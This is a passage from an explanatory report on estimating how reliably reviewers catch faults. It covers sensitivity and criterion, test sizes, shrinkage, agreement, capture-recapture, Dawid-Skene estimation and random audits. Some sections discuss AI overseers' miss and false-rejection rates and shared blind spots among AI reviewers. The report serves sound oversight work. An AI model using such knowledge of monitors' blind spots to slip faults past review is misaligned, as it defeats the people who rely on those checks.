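Strictness has its own measure, the criterion, which is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

criterion = −½(*z*(*c*) + *z*(*f*)).

It is negative for a reviewer who leans towards rejecting and positive for one who leans towards approving.

See (2015), in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, reported that 82 nuclear weapons inspectors, checking 140 parts for eight kinds of defect, rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly better than the industry average of 80%. But they also rejected 35% of the good parts. With *z*(85%) at 1.04 and *z*(35%) at −0.39, *d*′ is about 1.4 and the criterion is −0.33. At the same *d*′, inspectors who wrongly rejected only 10% of good parts would catch 56% of the defects, and those who wrongly rejected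 5% would catch 41%. Much of the 85% therefore came from strictness rather than skill at telling good parts from defective ones, and that strictness would lead plants to scrap good parts.

Measuring only the share of problems that reviewers catch can also hide a difference in skill. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Those who routinely read mammograms caught 85% of cancers, and the others caught 84%. But the routine readers wrongly flagged 34% of healthy women, compared with 44% for the others, so their *d*′ was about 1.45, compared with about 1.15 for the others.

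How strict a reviewer should be depends on how common faults are and how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false rejection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example with AI overseers in place of people. When the overseers saw a detailed record of how the work was done, their miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero, but their false rejection rate rose from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 items, half of them faulty, this change would prevent seven misses and add 105 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least fifteen times as harmful as a false rejection. If 1% of the items were faulty, a miss would have to be nearly 1,500 times as harmful.

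*d*′ describes a reviewer's performance on a particular set of cases, and harder cases lower it. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The pairs that showed different people were ones that commercial face recognition software had rated as similar enough to match. As these pairs became more alike, *d*′ fell from 1.81 for pairs that only a fairly loose software setting would match, to 1.70 for pairs in between, to 1.24 for pairs that even a strict setting would match.

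Edakoth and colleagues also concluded that people were less inclined to answer "different" for the most similar pairs. Their design can't establish this, because they compared all three levels of difficulty with the same few genuine matches. With *f* fixed, any fall in *z*(*c*) lowers *d*′ by the same amount and shifts the criterion by half as much. The results fit this pattern, since *d*′ changed by 0.57 and the criterion by 0.28. To compare strictness across levels of difficulty, a test needs sound items matched to each level.

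Second, pooled rates can understate skill. Suppose two reviewers both have a *d*′ of 2, but one is strict and the other lenient. The strict reviewer catches 98% of faults and wrongly rejects 50% of sound items, while the lenient one catches 50% of faults and wrongly rejects 2% of sound items. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a *d*′ of only 1.3. The weapons inspectors' *d*′ of 1.4 comes from pooled rates, so the typical inspector may have been more skilled than it suggests.

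The third concerns short tests, where a reviewer often catches every fault or wrongly rejects nothing, which makes *z* infinite. Each person in the face-matching study judged only twelve pairs, so Edakoth and colleagues could not calculate *d*′ for individuals. One remedy, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), is to add half a catch to the number of catches and one case to the number of faulty cases, and to do the same for false rejections and sound cases. But the length of the test then largely determines a perfect reviewer's *d*′, which is 4.0 with 20 faulty and 20 sound cases and 4.7 with 50 of each.

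### What tests have found

Forecasters who can't test their own reviewers can start from published error rates. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical inspection error rate of 20% to 30%. The minimum is about one in 1,000, but this applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject decisions. Some widely used methods do much worse than the typical rate. Liquid penetrant testing, which uses dye to reveal surface cracks, is among the most sensitive ways to find them, yet recent studies put its detection rate at about 50%.

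Experts who checked AI scores did about as badly. Dong and colleagues had twelve people with teaching experience score ten aspects of each of twelve videos. The experts then saw the AI's scores, 26 of which had been altered, and rated their agreement with each one on a five-point scale. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, they caught 44% of the altered scores and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. The AI also scored on a five-point scale, so a four-point error turned the worst possible score into the best or the reverse.

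The experts' catch rate of 44% is about half that of the weapons inspectors, mostly because the experts were less strict. Their *d*′ was about 1.1, and their criterion was 0.72, well on the lenient side. If they had objected to 35% of the correct scores, the same rate at which the inspectors rejected good parts, the same *d*′ would have given a catch rate of 77%.

The experts also often noticed an error without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was altered and 17% where it was correct. They had rated every video before they saw the AI's score, so those who thought the AI was wrong had no reason to change their rating. In a review chain, however, reviewers can also notice a fault without stopping the item, so a catch rate based on what they say they noticed will be higher than one based on what they stopped. The test should count whichever response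 would stop the item.

| Reviewers and items | Catch rate | False rejection rate | *d*′ | Implied catch rate if 10% of sound items were rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people, less similar faces (Edakoth and colleagues) | 91.5% | 33% | 1.8 | 70% |
| Inspectors, nuclear weapons parts (See) | 85% | 35% | 1.4 | 56% |
| Radiologists, 200 test mammograms | 84% | 36% | 1.4 | 53% |
| Untrained people, most similar faces (Edakoth and colleagues) | 79% | 33% | 1.2 | 48% |
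| First readers, routine mammograms in Denmark | 66% | 3% | 2.3 | 85% |
| Experts, AI scores of teaching videos (Dong and colleagues) | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 44% |

The Danish figures come from *Screening mammography*, which covers 54,808 screenings in and around Copenhagen. These readers have the second-lowest catch rate in the table but the highest *d*′, so catch rate alone is not enough to rank reviewers. The figures don't show that the Danish readers are better than the radiologists who took the test, because the two groups read different cases. The last column is only a rough guide because it assumes bell curves of equal width.

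Evidence from airports suggests that hiring for aptitude is a poor substitute for testing reviewers on cases with known answers. In the paper by See and colleagues, Ann Speed describes seven studies of baggage screening, with more than 1,000 security officers at ten airports. Differences between individuals were often far larger than the effect of anything the researchers varied. Her team tried to identify the best officers with simpler tests, including visual search, mental rotation, general intelligence and eyesight. No test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variance in accuracy in any sample of reasonable size.

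A test that explains 4% of the variance in scores on the real task has a correlation of 0.2 with those scores. If those scores had a standard deviation of eight percentage points, hiring only the applicants who scored in the top half on the test would raise average accuracy by about 1.3 points.

Other researchers have had more success predicting performance from tests. Leach and Morris (1998), in *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater*, found error rates of 47% and 24% for two ways of inspecting welds. Performance correlated strongly with scores on tests of visual search and of finding shapes hidden in a pattern. Rusconi, McCrory and Viding (2012), in *Self-Rated Attention to Detail Predicts Threat Detection Performance in Security X-Ray Images*, found that a questionnaire predicted scores on a simulated X-ray task. Speed's team also tried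 a hidden-shapes test, with far more people and with working officers, so their result is the safer guide for baggage screening. An aptitude test might work better elsewhere, but an employer would have to check it against seeded cases from the job.

Seeded cases give some information about how reviewers perform in daily work, but they are an imperfect substitute for it. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared test scores with three years of real results for 447 mammogram readers. Readers who did well in real screening at both finding cancers and clearing healthy women had higher test scores than those who did badly at both.

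### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded faults. The observed catch rate is 90%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 70% to 97%. This comes from Wilson's formula, in which *c* is the observed rate and *n* the number of faulty cases:

(*c* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/*n*).

The more familiar method, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, gives 77% to 103% and shouldn't be used on such small numbers. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side of 90% takes around 140 faulty cases, so the reviewer has to judge 1,400 items if only one in ten is faulty. If one reviewer catches 90% of faults and another catches 80%, each needs to judge about 200 faulty cases for the test to have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference between them.

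Most organisations cannot reach these numbers, and even well-funded research sometimes falls short. Speed and colleagues designed an airport test that took each officer two hours. According to their 2015 slides, the 187 officers who took it judged an average of 467 bags, which would include about 46 threats. For an officer who caught 90% of those threats, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. The slowest officer judged 85 bags, with perhaps eight threats among them. Sandia National Laboratories (2019), where Speed's team worked, said it could not share the study's results.

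A reviewer who catches every fault in a test still has an unknown miss rate. If the true miss rate is *q*, the probability of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate reasonably consistent with a perfect score. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −*q* for small *q*, this limit is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A reviewer with no misses in 60 cases could therefore be missing 5% of faults.

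A reviewer must catch 59 faults in a row to show 95% reliability with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁸ is just over it. If the test allows one miss, it needs 93 cases. Showing 99% reliability with the same confidence takes 299 straight catches. These tests also fail many good reviewers. A reviewer who catches 97% of faults has only a 17% chance of catching 59 in a row, and one who catches 99% has a 55% chance.

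Sensitivity is even harder to estimate precisely, because it combines two uncertain rates. If the reviewer who caught 18 of 20 faulty items also wrongly rejected two of 20 sound ones, *d*′ is 2.6, but the 95% interval is roughly 1.5 to 3.6. The reviewer could therefore be hardly better than the weapons inspectors, or so skilled that few organisations could hope to hire someone as good.

This arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent, but faults planted in the same document are not, because a reviewer who is tired or unfamiliar with the subject may miss them all. If a test has 20 faults, five in each of four documents, and the correlation between results within a document is 0.3, it gives about as much information as nine independent cases. (The formula is *n* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), for *n* faults in total, *k* faults per document and correlation *r*.) *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026)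 reports an example from AI code review. A difference in planted defects found appeared significant (*p* = 0.019) when the calculation assumed 24 independent observations, but was no longer significant after a correction for clustering.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the worst plausible value for each person can make a forecast too pessimistic. Suppose that five people each do a different step in a chain, and each has made no errors in 30 tests. The rule of three gives each person a lower limit of 90% reliability, and multiplying the five limits gives the chain a 59% chance of success. But it is very unlikely that all five are at their lower limits. If they are equally reliable, their combined 150 tests without an error limit the error rate to about 2%, which puts the chain's chance of success at 90% or more.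 They advise being candid rather than conservative, by combining the test result with whatever else one knows. When estimating a reviewer's reliability, the most useful other information is usually how colleagues did on the same test.

### Separating skill from luck

In a pool where everybody catches 90% of faults, scores on 20 faulty cases still have a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or 6.7 percentage points, from luck alone. The skill spread *s*, which several of the chain formulas require, is what remains after removing this noise. Variances add when skill and luck are independent, so

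*s*² = observed variance − *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*,

where *m* is the pool's mean. If the observed standard deviation is 0.08, the observed variance is 0.0064 and the noise is 0.0045. That leaves 0.0019, and a true skill spread of about 0.044, little more than half of what the scores seem to show.

Using the raw spread in reviewers' miss rates instead of the true spread inflates the forecast escape rate. When two equally skilled people check the same items independently, the average escape rate is the square of the mean miss rate plus *s*², the variance of miss rates across reviewers. With a mean miss rate of 10%, the forecast is 1.2% using the true spread and 1.6% using the raw spread.

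A range of scores can be misleading because luck alone spreads scores out. The 28 mammogram readers had catch rates from 63% to 97%, but the set contained only 30 cancers, and luck would typically have spread the scores of equally good readers from about 70% to 97%. Their false rejection rates ran from 15% to 66%, a much wider range than the 29% to 43% or so that luck would produce with 170 healthy cases. These radiologists clearly differed in how many healthy women they flagged, but there is much less evidence that they differed in how many cancers they caught.

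The noise formula somewhat overestimates the chance variation in scores when all reviewers judge the same cases, as they did here. If half the faults were obvious to everyone and half were invisible, to take an extreme example, every reviewer would score exactly 50%, and none of the scores would depend on luck. Subtracting the formula's full estimate therefore tends to understate how much the reviewers differ in skill on those cases.

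The estimate of skill spread is also imprecise when the pool is small. If the observed spread of 0.08 came from 20 reviewers, the true spread could be from zero to nearly 0.10. With 100 reviewers, the interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.06. Sometimes the observed variance is smaller than the noise, and the formula gives a negative number. Analysts usually treat the spread as zero in that case, but the zero means only that the test was too short to detect differences.

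Adams (2009), in RAND's *The Reliability of Provider Profiling*, uses the same split between skill and luck to judge whether scores are good enough to rank doctors. He divides the true variance by the observed variance and calls the result reliability, which is different from the reliability of a step. In the example it is 0.0019/0.0064, or 30%, so 70% of the variation in scores is due to luck. Adams calculates that if a manager picks the best quarter of a pool using a test with 30% reliability, about half of the people who truly belong in that quarter will be left out, and 16% of everyone else will be wrongly included. A common rule of thumb is to require 90% reliability for decisions about individuals. With a true spread of 0.044, reaching that level would take more than 400 faulty cases per person.

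The airport finding looks slightly better after accounting for this kind of luck, which no aptitude test can predict. If only 30% of the variance in officers' scores reflected true skill, a test that explained 4% of the total variance would explain about 13% of the variance due to skill, which would still be a weak basis for hiring.

The same ratio gives a better estimate of each person's true catch rate, by moving, or shrinking, the score towards the pool's average:

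estimate = *m* + reliability × (score − *m*).

A reviewer who caught all 20 faults gets an estimate of 93%, and one who caught 15 gets 85.5%. These estimates are less extreme than the raw scores because high scorers were probably lucky as well as skilled, and low scorers were probably unlucky. Luck affects a score less when a reviewer has more cases, so the estimate stays closer to the raw score. Someone who caught 80% of 20 faults gets an estimate of 87%, while someone who caught 80% of 100 faults gets 83%.

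Efron and Morris (1975) made the method famous with a baseball example in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*. They took 18 players' batting averages from their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season, shrank them towards the group's average and used the results to predict the rest of the season. James and Stein had shown in 1961 that shrinking reduces the expected total squared error when estimating several averages at once. Some individual estimates get worse, however, and a truly outstanding reviewer will look more ordinary than they are.

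Shrunken scores are for forecasting how individual reviewers will perform. They are unsuitable for estimating how much skill varies among reviewers, because they vary less than true skill does. In the example, the standard deviation is 8 points for raw scores, 4.4 for true skill and 2.4 for shrunken scores.

If trainees and senior staff took the same test, each person's score should move towards the average of their own group, provided that the groups are large enough for their averages to be reliable. The formula also assumes that skill varies smoothly around the mean, with no small group of people who can't do the job. It would give a reviewer who caught only 10 of 20 faults an estimate of 78%, but someone who really catches 90% of faults would do that badly only about seven times in a million. It would be better to retest or talk to such a reviewer before moving the score towards the average.

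## Estimating reliability when the right answers are unknown

Testing reviewers with seeded cases requires faults that can be planted safely and answers that experts accept. Some work meets neither condition. A bank can't easily invent a fraud as subtle as the ones it needs to catch, and in translation even experts disagree about what counts as an error. In *A Bayesian Approach to Translators' Reliability Assessment* (Miccheli, Leban and colleagues, 2022), two expert translators marked the errors in the same translations, and only 38% of the errors appeared on both lists.

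When the right answers are unknown, an organisation has to learn what it can about its reviewers' reliability from their verdicts on ordinary items. The cheapest way is to measure how often reviewers agree, and the most expensive is to pay better experts to re-examine what the reviewers approved.

### Agreement

Suppose reviewers A and B separately check the same 100 items. A rejects 20 and B rejects 15, including 10 that A also rejects. They therefore both approve 75 items and give the same verdict on 85.

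Some of that agreement would happen anyway. If A and B rejected items at random at these rates, they would both approve 68% and both reject 3%, so they would agree on 71%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Here it is (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ 0.29, or 0.48. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

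The formula for kappa doesn't use the correct answers, so kappa would still be 0.48 if A and B were right about every item they agreed on, or wrong about all of them. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. They also describe a milder case in which several people marking names in a collection of texts tended to miss the same hard names, which raised their agreement.

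A low kappa doesn't prove that reviewers are poor, because kappa also depends on how common faults are. If two reviewers each catch 90% of faults and wrongly reject 10% of sound items, with independent errors, their kappa is 0.64 when half the items are faulty and 0.25 when 5% are. Passonneau and Carpenter report a kappa of −0.053 for two people who are 90% accurate when 95% of items belong to one category, but they also used 90% as the rate of agreement. Two such people would agree only 82% of the time if their errors were independent.

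Adding reviewers who rely on the same information doesn't reveal whether their consensus is correct. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) prove this for AI agents that judge items through a shared representation, such as the features that similar models extract from a document. If the agents' verdicts depend on the truth only through that representation, a different set of items could be good and every verdict would stay the same. No statistic calculated from the verdicts can then distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one, however many agents there are. The same argument applies to people who all rely on one misleading document.

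Disagreement is more informative than agreement. When A and B give opposite verdicts, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 15% of items, their error rates must add up to at least 15%. Kappa, or the raw disagreement rate, is therefore useful for finding unclear instructions, though neither can show that a reviewer is accurate.

### Capture-recapture

Suppose someone examines the 25 items that A or B rejected and confirms that all of them are faulty. A found 20 of them, B found 15, and both found 10. Ecologists use figures like these to estimate how many animals live in an area. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many of those turn up in a second catch.

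B found 10 of A's 20 faults, which suggests that B catches about 50% of faults. A found 10 of B's 15, so A catches about 67%. If A's 20 faults are two-thirds of the total, there are 30:

total = (A's finds × B's finds) ÷ finds in common = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

A and B found 25 between them, so about five remain. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate.

This method works only if both people search the same items without knowing each other's results. If B sees only what A has approved, they can't find any of the same faults. Someone also has to confirm that the reported faults are real, because false alarms distort the estimated total. If four of the faults that only A reported were false alarms, the estimate would be 24, not 30.

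The estimate is also imprecise for small numbers. Chapman's version adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 29.5 here and still works when there are no finds in common. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give its variance. With *a* and *b* for the two reviewers' finds and *m* for those in common, it is

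(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)(*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*) ÷ ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)).

In the example, the standard deviation is 3.4, so the number of faults remaining could be anything from zero to about 11.

More data would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct for shared blind spots. Suppose the 100 items also contain 20 faults that neither reviewer can see. A and B still find 20 and 15 faults with 10 in common, and the estimate is still 30. The true total is 50, so A's catch rate is 40%, B's is 30%, and 25 faults remain instead of five. Smaller differences in difficulty also lower the estimate, because both reviewers tend to find the easy faults and their lists overlap more than they would by chance.

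El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured this effect by simulating two-person software inspections of documents with 30 defects each. They ran 1,000 inspections in each of 48 conditions, which differed in the inspectors' ability, the share of hard defects and how hard those defects were. They compared six estimators and recommended Chapman's.

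In one set of conditions, both inspectors had a 72% chance of finding each easy defect and an 8% chance of finding each hard one. When all the defects were easy, the median error of Chapman's estimate was zero. When a third were hard, the estimate was typically 27% too low, and when two-thirds were hard, it was 53% too low. In that last case, the inspectors found about 12 of the 30 defects, and the estimate of the total was typically only about 14. When the chances were closer together, at 48% for easy defects and 32% for hard ones, the estimate was only about 10% too low for either mix.

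El-Emam and Laitenberger also checked whether the estimate led to the right decision about reinspecting a document. The rule was to reinspect if the estimate implied that the pair had found less than 57% of the defects, the average for code inspections in an earlier review. Chapman's estimate did better than never reinspecting in most conditions, but it was often right less than 70% of the time. For very effective pairs, it was no better than never reinspecting and sometimes worse. When the pair found 12 of 30 defects, it led to the right decision in 2% of inspections, because it nearly always put the pair's share of defects found at 57% or more.

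Capture-recapture is more trustworthy as a lower limit on the number of missed faults than as an estimate of it. Chang and Zhang show that if one reviewer finding a fault never makes another less likely to find it, the formula gives the smallest number of missed faults consistent with the data. If that condition holds for A and B, they missed at least five faults and A caught at most 67%, apart from sampling error. The condition can fail when reviewers have different specialities. If A looks mainly for arithmetic errors and B for legal ones, their lists will barely overlap, and the formula will overestimate the number of missed faults.

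### Estimating the truth and the error rates together

Capture-recapture needs someone to confirm each find. With three or more reviewers, we can estimate reliability without that confirmation, under strong assumptions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a method for medical records, where several doctors might record different answers about the same patient and nobody knew which was right. The algorithm starts with a guess about which items are faulty and uses it to calculate each reviewer's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each item is to be faulty, and repeats the two steps.

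In an invented example, reviewers A, B and C each check the same 1,000 items. All three reject 87 of them. Only A and B reject 65, only A and C reject 29, and only B and C reject 17. A alone rejects 79, B alone 71 and C alone 67, and all three approve the other 585.

1. Guess the truth, for instance by majority vote. At least two reviewers reject 198 items, so treat those as faulty and the other 802 as sound.
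2. Calculate the error rates as if the guess were correct. A rejected 181 of the 198, which is a catch rate of 91%. B's is 85% and C's is 67%. Their false rejection rates are 10%, 9% and 8%, and prevalence is 19.8%.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item is faulty. For an item that only A rejected, multiply prevalence by A's catch rate and by the miss rates of B and C, which gives 0.0087. Then multiply the share of sound items by A's false rejection rate and by the rates at which B and C approve sound items, which gives 0.066. The probability is 0.0087 ÷ (0.0087 + 0.066), or 12%.
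4. Recalculate the error rates, counting each item as partly faulty and partly sound. An item with a probability of 12% counts as 0.12 of a faulty item and 0.88 of a sound one. Prevalence is the average probability.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the figures stop changing.

In this example, the estimates settle at a fault prevalence of 20%, catch rates of 90%, 80% and 60% for A, B and C, and a false rejection rate of 10% for each reviewer. An item that only A rejected has an estimated 19% chance of being faulty. Majority voting alone made B and C look better than these estimates do, because each reviewer's own vote helped decide what counted as a fault.

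The fitted model's estimate can also contradict the majority. In an example adapted from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of items are faulty, and two reviewers reject an item that a third approves. The two who reject it catch only 75% and 65% of faults and wrongly reject 40% and 30% of sound items. The third catches 90% of faults and wrongly rejects 20% of sound items. The probability that the item is faulty is only 11%.

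Estimating reviewers' reliability can improve accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three labels per item, in which an algorithm that did this recovered the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 81% for majority voting.

Two of the twelve simulated people were wrong more often than right, and without them the algorithm's advantage fell to between 3 and 3.5 percentage points.

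The method needs three reviewers. With two, there are five unknowns (prevalence, two catch rates and two false rejection rates), but the four possible combinations of verdicts supply only three independent figures. With three, there are seven unknowns and seven figures. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three reviewers are enough if their verdicts are informative and their errors independent. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can stop at a solution that isn't the best one, so it is worth running from several starting guesses. The verdicts alone don't show which of the algorithm's two groups is the faulty one, so the user has to assume that most reviewers are right more often than wrong.

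The crucial assumption is that reviewers' errors are independent given the truth about each item. Among faulty items, one reviewer's miss must not make another's more likely, and the same must hold for false rejections among sound items. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, write that people rarely, if ever, consider this assumption valid for medical tests. In their simulations, the model based on independence did badly under most patterns of dependence.

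If 50 of the 800 items that the algorithm counts as sound in the example were really faulty but looked sound to everyone, the verdicts would be the same. The algorithm would still estimate catch rates of 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C, but the true rates would be 74%, 66% and 50%. With three reviewers, estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven figures, so none are left to test the independence assumption. More complex models allow for dependence, but they need more reviewers or outside information.

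According to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming that tests err independently biases the results, but it is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. An organisation does the latter when it marks its reviewers against a fallible senior colleague.

Disputed answers cause a different problem, because the algorithm assumes that every item has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes applying it to judgments of whether content was safe, on which people legitimately disagreed. Because the algorithm treated their differences of opinion as mistakes, it estimated that they recognised safe content only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing.

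### Strictness and consistency from one review per item

Many organisations can afford only one review per item. Miccheli and colleagues show that these organisations can still learn something about their reviewers if each reviewer judges work by many people. They used more than 74,000 jobs from Translated, a translation company that also funded the study. In each job, one reviewer marked the errors in a translation, and the score was the number of errors per thousand words, with major errors counting double.

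Their model treats a score as the product of three factors: the difficulty of the language pair, the translator's tendency to make errors and the reviewer's strictness. If a reviewer's scores are typically 50% higher than other reviewers' scores for the same translators, the model attributes the difference to the reviewer's strictness. It also estimates the reviewer's consistency, meaning how much their scores vary around what the three factors predict. An organisation can correct for a reviewer who always reports 50% too many errors, but not for one who reports twice the true number on some days and half on others.

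About 20% of translations had no scored errors, including some long ones. A perfect score may mean an excellent translation or a careless review, so the model gives each reviewer a separate probability of finding nothing. Reviewers who never translated seemed more inclined to give perfect scores. Miccheli and colleagues suspect that the company had come to prefer friendly reviewers.

By the model's estimates, the company's most trusted translators made fewer errors, but as reviewers they were not clearly stricter or more lenient than others. Skill at producing work is therefore a poor guide to how strictly someone will review it. These translators and their deputies were slightly more consistent as reviewers. A typical deviation multiplied or divided the score by about 1.45 for them and 1.54 for everyone else.

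The model measures a reviewer's strictness only relative to other reviewers, so if everyone at the company overlooked the same kind of error, nobody would look lenient. A reviewer who was assigned difficult texts could also look strict, because the model accounts for the difficulty of the language pair but not of the individual text.

### Auditing approved items

All of these methods rely on assumptions about faults that nobody reported. In a random audit, the organisation looks for these faults directly by giving a random sample of approved items to experts who have more time, better information or better equipment than the original reviewers had.

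Chang and Zhang use a hypothetical conference to show what an audit adds. The conference receives 1,000 papers, and three AI reviewers nominate 200 of them. Human experts see only the nominated papers and accept 120. An acceptable paper is lost if no AI reviewer nominates it, much as a fault escapes if nobody flags it.

The experts' decisions show that 60% of the nominations were good, but not how many good papers the AI reviewers missed. The AI reviewers found 100% of the good papers if none of the other 800 was good, but only 13% if all 800 were.

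Records of who nominated each paper narrow this range. Each AI reviewer alone nominated 30 of the accepted papers, each pair nominated six that the third did not, and all three nominated 12. Among the papers that the third reviewer passed over, the first two therefore found 30 each separately and six in common. If their finds among these papers are not negatively related, the capture-recapture formula implies that all three reviewers missed at least 30 × 30 ÷ 6, or 150, good papers. Together they therefore found at most 44% of the good papers. The lower limit stays at 13%, because there may be good papers that none of them can recognise.

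An audit of 192 of the 800 papers would estimate the number of good papers missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. If the experts found 36 good papers in the sample, the estimate would be 150, and the AI reviewers would have found between about 38% and 55% of the good papers. The size of the audit doesn't depend on how many AI reviewers there are. A fourth AI reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30 good papers, though checking its nominations might take far less of the experts' time than the audit.

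*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports an audit of a literature search that had excluded 591 papers. Someone other than the person who had excluded the paper reread each of 122 papers, and seven turned out to belong in the review. The sample deliberately included extra papers from small categories. Corrected for this, the estimated rate of wrong exclusions was 4.5%, with an interval from 0.7% to 8.4%. At that rate, about 21 of the 469 papers that nobody reread would also have been wrongly excluded.

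Random sampling also solves capture-recapture's main problem, because whether an item is in the sample can't depend on whether the reviewers found its fault. Doerfler and colleagues used this design to count recurrences of breast cancer in Atlanta, combining existing reports with a check of 200 randomly chosen patients' records. The simplest version divides the number of new cases in the sample by the fraction sampled, then adds the cases already found. If experts audit 25 of the 75 items that A and B both approved and find two faults, the estimate is six missed faults and 31 in total, which gives A a catch rate of 65%. But because the audit found only two faults, the true number missed could be anywhere from two to 17.

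Audits need large samples when few approved items are faulty. Estimating the number of faulty items to within about 50% either way takes a sample containing roughly 16 of them. If one approved item in 200 is faulty, auditors would need to check about 3,200 items. Auditors who wrongly rejected 2% of sound items would also report about 64 false faults alongside the 16 real ones, so somebody has to confirm what they find. Auditors who miss faults make the estimate too low. Where experts dispute the right answer, an audit measures only how far reviewers agree with the auditors.

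### Choosing a method

If two people already review the same items, it takes little extra work to keep their verdicts separate and record who found what. These records give a minimum number of missed faults, provided that the reviewers don't specialise in different kinds of fault. The organisation can then have its experts check a random sample of the items both reviewers approved.

| Method | What it needs | What it estimates | How it fails |
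|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (kappa) | Two reviewers' verdicts on the same items | How far they apply the same standard | Shared errors raise it, and rare faults lower it |
| Capture-recapture | Two separate searches of the same items, with every find confirmed | Missed faults and each reviewer's catch rate | Shared blind spots make missed faults too few; different specialities make them too many |
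| Dawid and Skene's algorithm | At least three reviewers' verdicts on the same items | Prevalence, and each reviewer's catch rate and false rejection rate | It mistakes shared errors for the truth and differences of opinion for errors |
| Miccheli and colleagues' model | One score per item, from reviewers who judge many of the same people | Each reviewer's relative strictness and consistency | It can't detect a bias that all reviewers share |
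| Random audit | A random sample of approved items and better-resourced experts | Escapes and, with confirmed finds, catch rates | Rare faults require large samples, and auditors make errors too |

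## Adjusting test results for real working conditions

A random audit measures how reviewers perform in their ordinary work. In a test with seeded cases, faults are usually more common than at work, the session is shorter, and reviewers may realise they are being tested. These differences all tend to raise scores, so a forecaster should lower a test score before using it to calculate a chain's reliability.

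### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images cluttered with overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They were also much quicker to decide that an image contained no tool at the lowest rate.

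A leading explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other items, measured by *d*′, did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport officers were not significantly less affected than novices. The true average effect is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, often a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

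The prevalence effect was also larger when researchers told people after every item whether they had been right. Most items contain no target, so this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Many reviewers don't get this feedback at work, and Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies may overstate the effect for them. In some tasks, including matching faces and spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with feedback. When people classify items one at a time without feedback, they can even become more willing to put borderline cases in a category as real examples get rarer. It is therefore safer to assume the prevalence effect for someone searching an X-ray than for someone judging whether an expense claim is reasonable.

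How often each kind of fault occurs matters, as well as how often faults occur overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in simulated baggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They may also have been less familiar with what the rarest items looked like. A reviewer who regularly finds wrong totals on invoices could easily miss a forged signature if one appears only once a year.

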